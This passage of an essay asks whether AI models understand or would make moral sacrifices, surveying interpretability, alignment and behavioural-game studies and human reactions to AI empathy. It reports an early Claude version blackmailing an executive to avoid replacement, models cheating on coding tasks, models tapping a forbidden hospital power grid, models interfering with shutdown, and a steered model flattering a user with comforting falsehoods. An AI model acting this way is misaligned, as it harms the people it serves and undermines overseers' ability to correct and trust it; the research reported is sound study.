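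The researchers selected the 2,048 features, out of more than eight million, most strongly linked to this difference. Each had to show the same pattern in eight other versions of the game, for example with $20 to divide or with "egoistic" in place of "selfish". They then checked which other tasks activated these features. One group of 327 was relatively more active on tasks that call for a quick association, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Another group of 328 was relatively more active on tasks that take several steps, such as math problems.

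Next, they gave the model the generous prompt but patched in feature values from the selfish one. Patching the multistep group reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Patching the quick group reduced it by only 1.0 point, not much more than the 0.6 points for a random sample of the features in neither group. Patching generous values into the selfish prompt increased giving in a similar way.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the features by the words they promote. "Strategy" features promote words like "zero", "keep" and "split", while "sentiment" features promote words like "hate", "guilt" and "joy". Patching the strategy features substantially changed giving, but patching the sentiment features had little effect.

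Finally, the researchers combined the quick and multistep features into a single direction and steered the model along it in other games, without telling it to be generous or selfish. In the Trust Game, a player can send money to a partner, who receives triple the amount and may send some of it back. The model normally sent 16.4% of its money, but it sent 43.2% when steered toward generosity and 2.8% when steered toward selfishness. Steering barely affected its answers to three short math puzzles, so it did not simply make the model write larger or smaller numbers.

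### Generosity without feeling

The result about strategy and sentiment suggests that a model can be generous without anything like sympathy. It might share money the way people split a restaurant bill, by applying an idea of what is fair. People are sometimes generous in this way too. A woman who has decided to give a tenth of her income to charity may feel nothing when the payment goes through, in which case no warm feeling caused the gift.

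But the experiment is weak evidence for this. The model had to answer with a single whole number, and the researchers' list of strategy words includes "0", "40", "50" and "60". A feature that promotes "50" can therefore raise the gift directly, unlike one that promotes "sad". If a feature promoted both strategy and sentiment words, the researchers counted it as strategy. The model also had to answer immediately, so it never wrote a sentence about the other player in which sentiment might have made a difference.

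Zhang and colleagues found that 89.9% of the sentiment features were negative, and they suggest that these features may relate more to avoiding states such as guilt than to seeking moral satisfaction. That would make the model a little like Victor, the father who goes into the fire because he dreads the guilt. But the features hardly affected how much the model gave, so we can learn little from them about why it gave.

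It is also doubtful that the "generous" direction represents concern for the other player. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide the money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Steering the model in the generous direction made it offer more as proposer but also demand more as responder. A player who cared mainly about the other person would demand less. A preference for even splits would explain both results.

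Even if the result holds up, it comes from one small model and a task with imaginary money and no danger. A rule about fair shares would be little help in the burning house, because a father can't divide survival evenly between himself and his daughter.

### Moral categories inside models

A model that understands the father should be able to distinguish concern for a child from other moral concerns, such as respect for authority. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched 14 models for five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They found a direction for each concern by comparing a model's average activity on different kinds of moral scenario. Then they tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern.

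Seven of the 14 models had been trained only to predict text, without the usual further training. In all of them, the directions separated the posts better than chance, though sometimes not by much. So learning to predict text seems to be enough for a model to form distinct moral categories. Steering also changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, pushing harder along the concern's direction steadily increased the weight the model's answers gave it.

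In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured the similarity between the directions that represent six moral categories in three small models. The similarity would be 1 if a model had only a general signal for moral topics, and about 0 if the categories had nothing in common. The average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a similar set of nonmoral concepts, so the categories are separate but related.

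The paper also looks at dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to give a dying patient a painkiller. The direction for a conflict between care and authority was partly a combination of the separate directions for care and for authority, but most of it was specific to the conflict. A father who pushes past a firefighter to reach his child faces the same kind of conflict.

Reblitz-Richardson regards this kind of structure as a precondition for moral reasoning. The structure does not prove that a model reasons morally, since a library also keeps its books on loyalty and obedience on separate but nearby shelves, and a library cannot reason about morality.

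### Features that follow the word "morally"

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about calling any part of a model moral. Researchers often compare prompts like "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" with a version about mocking the child. A part of the model that affects the answer might respond to morality, to good and bad conduct of any kind, or just to the word "morally".

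To separate these possibilities, Liga and colleagues used 227 pairs of short phrases, which five people had checked. Some pairs differed morally, while others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the use of evidence. A third group contrasted better and worse things, such as a harvest after steady rain and one after a drought. They tested 14 models on every pair, with and without the word "morally".

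Ten attention heads, parts that bring in information from earlier words, had already been identified in each model as having a large effect on moral answers. These heads were about equally important for judging rude or careless behavior, and they also mattered for the moral scenarios of Hendrycks and colleagues. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

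This doesn't show that the models fail to understand morality, because people may also use one general capacity to judge good and bad. Elstein and Hurka's analysis of thick concepts requires only such a capacity.

The sparse features that had looked moral mostly responded to the word "morally". They activated almost as strongly on "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on a moral phrase, and barely activated when the word was missing. A feature that seems to represent morality may therefore only detect a word. The altruism study has a similar problem, because its features came from prompts containing "generous" or "selfish". Its steering experiments partly address this, since steering had effects on prompts that contain neither word.

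Even so, the models usually identified which kind of standard applied. When completing a phrase that said what something was "a matter of", they favored people's choice of standard 81% to 92% of the time.

Liga and colleagues also compared harm to others with harm to oneself, for example driving without fastening a child's seatbelt and driving without fastening one's own. In 11 of 28 tests, the models judged the harm to others more strongly, and in none did they judge it less strongly. Understanding self-sacrifice requires this distinction, since the father accepts a risk for himself that he would never accept for his daughter. But the parts of the models the researchers had identified explained little of this difference in judgment.

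### Emotion concepts in Claude

The clearest evidence that an internal representation can drive complicated behavior comes from Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable than Llama-3.1-8B but no longer among Anthropic's newest models. They had it write stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they took the model's average internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a direction for each emotion, such as "loving" or "desperate".

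These directions respond to a text's meaning, not only its wording. In one test, a user cheerfully reports that they took Tylenol and their pain is gone. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became more active, although the user sounded just as happy. Changing the dose resembles moving the girl from the bed to the mailbox.

To test whether the directions affect the model's behavior, the researchers used a fictional story in which an AI assistant is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Steering it toward "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering it toward "calm" lowered it to 0%.

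The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time when they steered it strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they steered it strongly toward it. In one example of steering toward "desperate", the model cheated although nothing it wrote sounded desperate, so a reader could not have guessed the cause from the transcript. This is a good reason to examine the model's internal workings.

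Steering can push a model into states it rarely reaches by itself. But even without steering, the "desperate" direction tended to be more active on prompts that led to more blackmail. The researchers add that emotion concepts are only one of many influences on such behavior.

The "loving" direction matters most for the question about the father. In eight test conversations, it was always more active just before the model's reply than at the end of the user's message, even when the user had complained that the last answer was useless. Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model toward "loving" while it answered a frightened user who believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained that these were probably coincidences and suggested a way to check. With steering, it called the paintings a "profound gift" and ended its reply with a heart.

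The steered answer sounds more loving, but someone who loved the painter would probably want them to stop being afraid of something that isn't real. At this strength, the direction seems to produce affectionate language more than concern for the person's good. But people also tell comforting falsehoods to those they love.

### Love and a representation of love

A representation of love is something in the model that stands for love and helps it write about what loving people say and do. Having one is different from loving a child, which means caring about that particular child for her own sake, usually for life. Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns they found "functional emotions" and stress that these don't imply that the model feels anything.

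The directions mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no good evidence of a lasting emotional state. A parent's love is different because it lasts, so a father still loves his daughter while he is filling out a tax form. The researchers note that the model might instead keep track of emotions by looking back at earlier parts of the text.

The model also used much the same directions for any speaker, whether the assistant or a character in a story. Similarly, a novelist can use her idea of love to write a tender scene without loving the child she has invented.

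This sharing looks a bit like simulation, but the order seems to be reversed. The childless friend starts from her own feelings, whereas Claude first learned to predict text about other people. Its developers then trained it to write as an assistant, and the assistant seems to reuse the same emotion concepts. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a commentary from Stanford, calls it debatable whether how a language model computes emotions can teach us about the brain.

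Theory-theory and the views of Scheler and Williams require only that the model represent love, not that it share the feeling or the values. It would still matter whether the representation is accurate and whether the model uses it to explain the father's actions. On these views, simulating an understanding of love could amount to understanding it, even if simulating love does not amount to feeling it.

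Other positions require more than that. Bailey's humane understanding and Dilthey's reliving of an experience both require feeling. On the view Wales takes from Augustine, an observer must actually love. Grimm and O'Brien are harder to classify, because they think an observer must see something good in the father's aim or judge his act permissible. The attention heads that Liga and colleagues studied help produce such verdicts. Searle would say the verdicts are only more symbols, while Dennett might accept them as judgments if they were connected to enough other abilities.

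Researchers could test whether a model uses such representations to explain the father's actions. They could give it the story in which his daughter is by the bed, find the pattern that represents where he believes she is, and replace it with the pattern from the mailbox version. If the model then explained why he stayed on the lawn, its explanation would depend on what he believed. They could also remove the representation of love and see whether the model still predicted that he would run straight past a box of cash. None of the studies described here tried either experiment.

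## Whether a model that understands sacrifice would make one

Suppose the two experiments showed that a model's explanation of the rescue depends on where the father thought his daughter was and how much he loved her. That wouldn't show that the model wanted the girl to live. A kidnapper can understand a child's parents without caring about the child. An AI system that controlled the locks in the burning house could understand the father just as well and still leave the door locked.

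### The genie that knows

People who study the risks of advanced AI have argued about this gap for years. In one of their best-known stories, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which is also about a fire, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines that your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't reach her. You have an Outcome Pump, a device that makes any outcome you specify more likely. It doesn't understand English, so you show it a photo of your mother and ask for the greatest possible distance between her and the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if the genie granting it shares all the values behind it.

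Unlike the Outcome Pump, which understands nothing, an intelligent machine could understand what you wanted and still not do it. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this point in 2013 with a phrase that became a slogan, "the genie knows, but doesn't care." A very intelligent AI would know that you wanted your mother alive, but it would act on the goals its programmers gave it, and they would have had to write those goals before it was intelligent enough to help them. If they told it to maximize her distance from the building, it could later work out precisely what they had meant and still maximize the distance.

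The programmers could instruct the AI to adopt better goals once it understood what those were. But they would have to code that instruction too, and a mistake in it could be just as disastrous.

MIRI's researchers compared such an AI to people who use contraception, in a passage that Matthew Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. People can learn that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to children, but learning this doesn't make them adopt reproduction as their own aim or conclude that contraception is wrong.

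### What GPT-4 changed

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would obviously not recommend an explosion to get someone's mother out of a building. Barnett argued that this should make people at MIRI more optimistic about alignment, the task of getting AI to pursue what people want. An AI assistant can fail because its instructions don't capture what people want, or because it pursues other goals. In Barnett's view, MIRI had expected both problems to be hard, and GPT-4 had made the first look much easier. Instead of writing down everything people value, programmers could ask a language model how good an outcome was and use its answer as the goal of another system.

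Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He also thought people misremember Bensinger's genie. On his reading, the genie cares a great deal about the goal it received but not about what its programmers intended.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the difficulty was shaping what it prefers. Human values are complicated, so a system is unlikely to end up with exactly those values by luck, however accurately it can describe them. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* explaining that the story is about what an AI would need to want, not what it could understand.

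Another critic pointed out that a programmer could also have the system dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. This takes very little code, but nobody thinks it would solve alignment. A defender of Barnett's position answered that a stranger would be slow and know nothing about the situation, whereas a built-in language model could follow the system's whole train of thought. That would make the advice better, but it doesn't explain why the system would act on it.

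Others in the discussion doubted that we can separate what a language model predicts from what it prefers. Stephen McAleese noted that the program that scores a model's answers during further training usually starts out as a language model, so what it has learned about human values can affect which answers are rewarded. Vojta Kovarik thought that current models do care about our preferences, but that the important question is whether they care robustly, meaning that they have no competing goals, apply their concern correctly in new situations, and keep it under much greater pressure.

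*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* grants that GPT-4 might merely "understand" human morality without caring about it, but finds it simpler and more plausible that the model's good behavior will carry over to new situations, as we would expect of a well-behaved person.

Barnett gives good evidence that models know what people value, but much weaker evidence that they care, because a polite answer about a burning building requires no sacrifice from the model, and the kidnapper could give the same answer.

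### Judging that one ought to act

Internalists about moral judgment hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Suppose a man outside the burning house says that he ought to go in. We would expect him to feel some pull toward the door, even if fear keeps him where he is. If he felt none, many of us would doubt, as internalists do, that he meant what he said. Externalists think that the judgment and the motivation are separate, so the man may mean what he says and simply not care about doing what he ought to do.

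The externalist David Brink appealed to the amoralist, a person who recognizes moral requirements but is indifferent to them. Most of us seem able to imagine such a person, and psychopaths may be real examples. An internalist can answer, as R. M. Hare did, that when an amoralist calls an act good, he means only that other people call that kind of act good.

Michael Smith defended internalism by pointing out that when people change their minds about what they should do, their motivation reliably changes too. A woman who becomes convinced that she should vote for the other party normally becomes inclined to vote for it. An externalist can explain this by saying she has a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith objected that this isn't what mainly motivates good people. The father wants his daughter to live, and it would be strange if he mainly wanted to do the right thing, whatever that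 turned out to be.

But Smith allowed for exceptions when people are not fully rational. A severely depressed mother may know she ought to get up and comfort her son, yet feel no inclination to.

Externalists and internalists can both accept that the genie is possible. An externalist can say that it knows saving the mother would be good and doesn't care, while an internalist can say that it knows which outcomes people call good but makes no such judgment itself. Ruling the genie out requires the stronger view that any sufficiently rational being would conclude that it ought to save people and would therefore want to. A model's skill at predicting what people approve of does not support that view, since the model could have the same skill if the view were false.

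We also often think self-sacrifice goes beyond duty. A neighbor can sincerely call the father's act magnificent without thinking that she ought to run into fires herself, and internalism doesn't imply that she has any motivation to do so. So even an internalist shouldn't expect a model to make a sacrifice just because it admires one.

### Advice to a friend

A better way to find out whether a model cares is to offer it a generous choice that requires giving something up. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) compared what 24 models associate with altruism, how they describe themselves and what they choose.

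To measure associations, Andric had the models sort 32 words into "self-interest" and "other-interest". A score of 1 meant a model put every positive word under other-interest and every negative word under self-interest, while random sorting would score about 0. The models averaged 0.87. But the positive words included "selfless" and "altruistic", and the negative ones included "selfish" and "self-serving", so a model could sort most of them correctly from their definitions alone. Andric says the test measures the meanings of words more than unconscious attitudes.

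The models chose between a selfish option and a generous one in 17 scenarios, such as keeping $100 or donating all of it. (In a pilot study that also offered a balanced option, every model chose it every time.) The models chose the generous option 65.6% of the time on average, ranging from 47.9% for Mistral Nemo to 85.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models with stronger associations were not reliably more generous. The correlation was 0.22, which could easily be due to chance with only 24 models. A real link would also have been hard to detect because so many models had nearly perfect association scores.

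The models also rated themselves on 15 statements about altruism, averaging 77.5% of the way up the scale. Andric concludes that they overestimate their own altruism by about 12 percentage points. This comparison is doubtful because a self-rating and a rate of generous choices measure different things. Someone who rates her helpfulness 5.65 out of 7 isn't predicting that she will make the generous choice in 77.5% of dilemmas.

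A bigger problem is that the models have nothing to lose from their choices. To discourage evasive answers, Andric told them that they were advising a friend. He acknowledges that they were therefore recommending altruism to somebody else. In the published example closest to the burning house, a stranger is drowning and the friend can wait for help or swim out. A model that recommends waiting may be trying to protect the friend, and lifeguards would probably give the same advice.

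### Moving to a worse neighborhood

In other experiments, the models play the people who bear the cost. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, simulated a town of 225 residents, all run by the same model. The town has nine neighborhoods that hold 50 people each. Residents are happiest when their neighborhood is half full, where their satisfaction is 1. If ρ is the fraction of places taken, satisfaction is 2ρ below half full and 1.5 − ρ above it, so crowding lowers satisfaction less than emptiness does.

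This creates a conflict between the individual and the group. Suppose that one neighborhood has 20 residents, with a satisfaction of 0.8 each, and another has 30, with a satisfaction of 0.9 each. From the formula, we can work out what happens when one person moves:

| Move | Change for the person who moves | Change for everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| From the emptier to the fuller neighborhood | +0.08 | −1.28 |
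| From the fuller to the emptier neighborhood | −0.06 | +1.32 |

Li and colleagues sorted the models into "Adaptive Egoists" and "Altruistic Optimizers". Among the egoists, o3-mini made no altruistic moves, and 54.5% of its moves were egoistic. Among the optimizers, 53.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves and 51.9% of DeepSeek-R1's were altruistic. Both optimizers spread the residents perfectly evenly, while o3-mini's town reached only about 86% of the highest possible total satisfaction.

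The researchers then added a public message board. The share of altruistic moves rose from zero to 22.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the egoists, but stayed at zero for o3-mini and fell from 31.2% to 6.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1, an optimizer.

These figures overstate how much the models sacrificed, because "altruistic" moves include ones that helped the group without making the mover less satisfied. Li and colleagues had also instructed the residents to consider both their own satisfaction and the town's. A model could reasonably follow these instructions by choosing the move that produces the highest total satisfaction, and it would then accept a loss of 0.06 for a gain of 1.32 without caring about anybody. The researchers say that the models do more than calculate, but part of their evidence is what the models wrote. Gemini described one move as a "small hit to my personal reward", and a model that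 only added up satisfaction might write the same thing.

### The hospital's electricity

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) had 11 models play a survival game. Four copies of a model have to stay alive for 13 turns, and each loses one unit of power per turn. They can draw power from a shared battery, give some of their own to another player, or tap a forbidden grid for 10 units. The instructions warn that the grid supplies hospitals and homes and that using it directly harms people, although nobody in the simulated town can die.

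Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never tapped the grid. Qwen-2.5-72B tapped it an average of 31.3 times per game when power was scarce, out of 52 possible turns. It also tapped the grid 19.7 times when every player began with enough power to survive the whole game, which fear of running out can't easily explain. The model may have been treating power as a score to increase, as people do in many video games, rather than putting its own survival above human lives.

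Some models that left the grid alone were removed from the game when their power ran out. This may not have been self-sacrifice, even though they accepted "death" without harming people in hospitals. When power was scarce, all four players could have survived by taking 2.5 units each from the shared battery, and the models hardly ever gave each other power. They may simply have obeyed the rule about the grid and managed the battery badly, in which case leaving the grid alone was not a sacrifice.

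### Paying to punish unfairness

People sometimes give up money to punish a stranger who has treated another stranger unfairly. Psychologists call this altruistic punishment, although the punisher may be acting out of anger and the victim may gain nothing. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated participants run by four models. Each participant saw how someone had divided 30 points with another person, and could give up between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points, depending on the round, to reduce the divider's points to zero.

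The models punished more often than people did, and for o3-mini the odds of punishing were about 12 times as high. People punished more as the division became more unfair, while the models' rate jumped when the division went from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high. The price of punishing also affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when the price was higher.

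Asking participants to report their emotions made punishment more likely in both people and models. Liu and colleagues conclude that emotion guides the models' decisions, sometimes more strongly than it guides people's. But the researchers had also given each simulated participant a persona. A model that has just written that its character is furious has a good reason to make the character act furious, whether or not the model feels anything.

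### Nothing to lose

The indifference to the size of the loss suggests an objection to all these experiments. A father who dies in a fire loses the rest of his life, while a model that gives up nine points loses nothing it could have used. When its power runs out in the survival game, the researchers can run the same program again a minute later. If the model has nothing to lose, no choice it makes can be a sacrifice. It may just be writing a story about a generous machine, as Llama may have done when it gave away imaginary dollars.

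The objection applies equally to selfish choices. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a very small model that must choose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper treats KEEP as resembling self-preservation, but warns that it does not demonstrate a motive or intention to survive. By the same reasoning, STOP would not demonstrate a willingness to die.

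Some models tapped the grid more often when power was scarce. A defender of the experiments could say they acted as if they had more to lose, but a character in a story would become more desperate too. To test whether the idea of survival affects the models' behavior, researchers could replace power with a meaningless counter called "zim" and never mention survival. If a model tapped the grid just as often to keep its zim high, it was playing for points. If it tapped less often, the idea of survival made a difference, though we still couldn't tell whether the model was afraid for itself or writing about a frightened machine.

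A more informative test would make helping require the model to give up something it already pursues without having been assigned a character. Finishing its task may be one such goal. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* mentions an evaluation in which some more advanced models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to complete unfinished work. Suppose such a model is halfway through a long programming job when it finds a message saying that a clinic urgently needs the same computer. Giving up the computer would destroy the work, and the model's instructions don't mention the clinic or generosity. A model that gave it up would be abandoning something it had been working toward. That would be a loss *to the model* only if things can be good or bad for it, which no experiment on its choices can settle.

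The objection that a model may only be playing a role matters less when we ask how safe it is. A model that taps a real hospital's electricity while playing a desperate machine is just as dangerous as one that does it to survive. These experiments are therefore better evidence of what models might do than of what motivates them. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and they may choose differently.

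### A mother's instinct

In 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI a "maternal instinct" so that it would value people's needs above its own. Maria Baer reports his reasoning in *AI is not your mom*, an opinion column in the Christian magazine WORLD. Hinton thinks AI may one day be able to overpower us, and the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

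This implies that understanding people is not enough. A mother often doesn't know why her newborn is crying, but she gets up anyway. The kidnapper may understand the child's parents far better than the mother understands her baby, but Hinton would not want him in charge.

Compassion combines noticing that someone is suffering with wanting to relieve it, and there is a more general argument for giving it to AI. Most people have selfish reasons to treat others decently, because anyone they mistreat could retaliate or refuse to help them later. A very powerful AI might have no such reasons, so it would need to want people to be well for their own sake.

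It is much less clear how to make a model willing to sacrifice. In 2018, Hannah Rashkin and colleagues released EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 25,000 conversations about emotional situations, and models trained on it gave replies that people rated as more empathetic. But that training rewards saying the right words, which people can also learn to do without caring.

Mohammadi and Yavari tried to influence actions instead. After a player in their survival game tapped the grid, the program added a sentence to that player's instructions saying that the player felt strong guilt and an impulse to make up for its mistake. After a generous act, the program added a message about satisfaction. With these messages, Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped the grid on 15% of its turns when power was scarce, down from 69%, and players began to apologize and share their power.

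They also tried putting the same moral and emotional directions in the instructions from the start. When power was scarce, Qwen-2.5-72B then tapped the grid 20.8 times per game, compared with 6.9 times when the guilt came after each offense. Some players planned to take the power first and make amends later. But the two methods worked about equally well for Gemini under scarcity, and when power was plentiful, both models tapped the grid less with the directions given in advance. So there is little reason to think that simulated guilt works better in general.

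Even where it works, it imitates Victor's fear of guilt. Hinton wants something closer to Adam's concern for his child. If someone deleted the sentence about guilt, Victor would lose his reason to behave well.

Writing in WORLD, Baer agrees with Hinton that relationships without selflessness turn into power struggles, but she denies that anyone can build selflessness into a machine. She thinks selflessness makes no practical sense and "must be chosen, and chosen again and again". In her view, only humans can choose it, because God made them in his image. She adds that evolution can't explain selflessness, but Hamilton's rule accounts for at least the parental kind.

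Baer's point about choice does not depend on that claim. We admire a parent who gets up for the fifth time in a night more if staying in bed was a real option. But a mother doesn't choose her maternal instinct, and we don't usually say that this makes what she does for her baby less selfless. Baer writes that the Holy Spirit has to give us selflessness and that we must choose to ask for it. So she accepts that selflessness can come from outside a person, provided the person wants it. A machine whose makers installed the instinct would not have asked for it, just as the mother did not ask for hers.

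Some AI researchers have also rejected the proposal. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, called it the wrong way to frame the problem and argued for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Yudkowsky's argument about preferences raises another difficulty. "Maternal instinct" describes what we would like an AI to want but doesn't explain how a programmer could make it want that, and a slightly wrong version could be terrible. Human mothers also favor their own children over other people's, so programmers would have to decide whether the AI's "baby" was its owner, its country or everyone alive.

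Li's worry would remain even if they got all of this right. A mother who would run into a fire for her three-year-old also decides when he goes to bed and which cupboards stay locked. She expects to stop when he grows up, but we might never count as grown up compared with a far more intelligent machine.

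## Whether people feel understood by a machine

A woman who asks a chatbot why her brother went back into a burning house may only want to feel that someone understands, and may not care whether the chatbot would give up anything for her. Many people now turn to AI for this. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) cites surveys in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI as a conversation partner and a third of people in the UK had used it for emotional support.

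Experiments on how people react to this support have found that they often like a model's words better than another human's, but tend to like the same words less if they think a machine wrote them.

### The same reply under two labels

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation they were facing. Each person got a reply from either a human or Bing Chat, an early Microsoft chatbot, and was told, correctly or not, which of the two had written it. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from a machine made them feel less heard. The two effects roughly canceled out, so people who were told the true author felt about equally heard by either.

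Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, removed differences in wording between human and AI replies by putting human or AI labels on replies that an AI had written. Their nine studies had 6,282 participants. In the first, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply they believed was being written by either another participant or an AI. GPT-4 wrote all the replies, but people who thought theirs came from a human rated it as more empathetic (d = 0.34).

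A d of 0.34 means that the difference between the two groups' averages is 0.34 times the typical spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the human-label group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI-label group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

Rubin and colleagues distinguish three parts of empathy: understanding what someone feels, feeling it with them, and caring about them. The AI label hurt replies most when they emphasized feeling and caring. It would presumably hurt "My heart aches for you" more than "You must have been terrified for him."

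Dora Zhao, a doctoral student, repeated Rubin's first study with Gemini 2.5 Flash for a class project (*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, 2025). Zhao analyzed responses from 272 people and found a somewhat larger effect (d = 0.47). The label clearly lowered ratings of feeling and caring, but its effect on understanding was smaller and could have been due to chance. Rubin's first study did not find this difference between the parts of empathy, but a later one did.

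Participants in Rubin's studies who believed a human had replied but suspected an AI had helped also felt less empathy and support. This is weaker evidence than the label experiments provide, because a stiff or generic reply might have caused both the suspicion and the disappointment. Zhao found no reliable link of this kind.

### GPT-4 and the crisis volunteers

The human writers in such experiments are often ordinary people recruited online, who may not be very good at comforting strangers. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) therefore compared GPT-4 with more skilled writers in four experiments with 556 participants. The human replies came from people selected for their compassionate writing in the first two experiments, and from five trained volunteers at a Canadian crisis hotline in the other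 two.

In the third experiment, 247 people read descriptions of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a volunteer and one from GPT-4. They rated GPT-4's replies higher for compassion on a five-point scale, by 0.83 points without labels and 0.38 points with them. They picked GPT-4's reply as the better one 74% of the time without labels and 62% with them.

The volunteers normally talk to people on the phone, where they can ask questions and leave silences, so a short written reply is not a fair test of their skill. The participants also weren't the people who needed comforting, and a reply can seem compassionate to an onlooker but miss what is bothering the person who receives it.

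In the last experiment, every reply had an accurate label, and GPT-4's lead over the volunteers was larger for caring (0.55 points) than for understanding (0.24 points). This seems to conflict with Rubin's finding that an AI label greatly lowers ratings of caring. But the participants rated whether a reply expressed things like support and concern, which they could judge from the words alone. They could have given GPT-4 a high score without believing that it cared about anyone.

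*Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes a review that pooled 13 comparisons and found that AI scored higher on perceived empathy. It warns that many of these studies used stand-ins for patients and relied heavily on unvalidated measures. In one well-known comparison, the chatbot's replies were also much longer than the doctors', and a tired doctor may care more about a patient than a short reply suggests.

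### Choosing a human anyway

Outside a laboratory, people usually know whether they are writing to a person or a program, and they can choose. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) gave people this choice in four studies. In the first three, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep, and chose a reply from a human or from an AI. The AI was GPT-4o in the first two studies and the older GPT-4 in the third.

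Participants chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time, depending on the study, but rated the AI's replies as more empathetic. The AI's lead depended on who wrote the human replies. In the second study, where undergraduate research assistants wrote them, the AI led by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. In the third, which used replies from crisis volunteers and other skilled writers, it led by only 0.18 points.

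The fourth study used real situations from the participants' own lives, and the AI led by 0.26 points. But participants received an AI reply only for situations where they had asked for one. They may have taken the problems they found easier to talk about to the AI and the harder ones to a person, which would have made it harder for the person to satisfy them.

According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some of Rubin's participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get one immediately from a chatbot. But in two of Wenger's studies, about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Desmond Ong points out that he can text an AI at 2 a.m. and it will stay with him for as long as he needs.

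### A study that mostly found no effect

Festor and colleagues expected people to rate a text lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but mostly did not find this. Participants read advice to a friend facing a breakup. Humans had written half of the texts and GPT-4 the other half, and the labels were sometimes false. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no statistically reliable effect on any of four ratings.

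The researchers worried that participants hadn't paid enough attention to the label, since 288 people were excluded because they could not remember it. In a second experiment with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page. The AI label now lowered ratings of overall quality (d = 0.26) and of how much the author seemed to share the reader's emotions (d = 0.21). Its effects on ratings of understanding and caring did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance.

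These results challenge the earlier studies less than they seem to. In the first experiment, texts labelled as AI-written had the lowest average on all four ratings, whether a human or GPT-4 had written them, though the differences were small. Participants were judging advice for an imaginary friend, while Rubin's participants had just described something that had happened to them. People who aren't looking for comfort may not care much whether the author feels anything.

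### What people believe about machines

Any effect of the label must come from what people believe about AI. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) write that people see AI as unable to truly feel or care, but the studies they cite are from 2007 and 2010, long before people could confide in ChatGPT.

More recent answers are harder to interpret. In Festor's second experiment, participants rated whether the author of a text "seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee". For texts labeled as written by AI, the average rating was 3.08 out of 5, slightly above the middle of the scale. Some participants may believe that an AI has emotions, but others may have meant only that the text sounded as if its author did. Wenger's participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people may have answered as if the AI were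 a person, or may not have considered that writing a kind reply takes an AI no effort.

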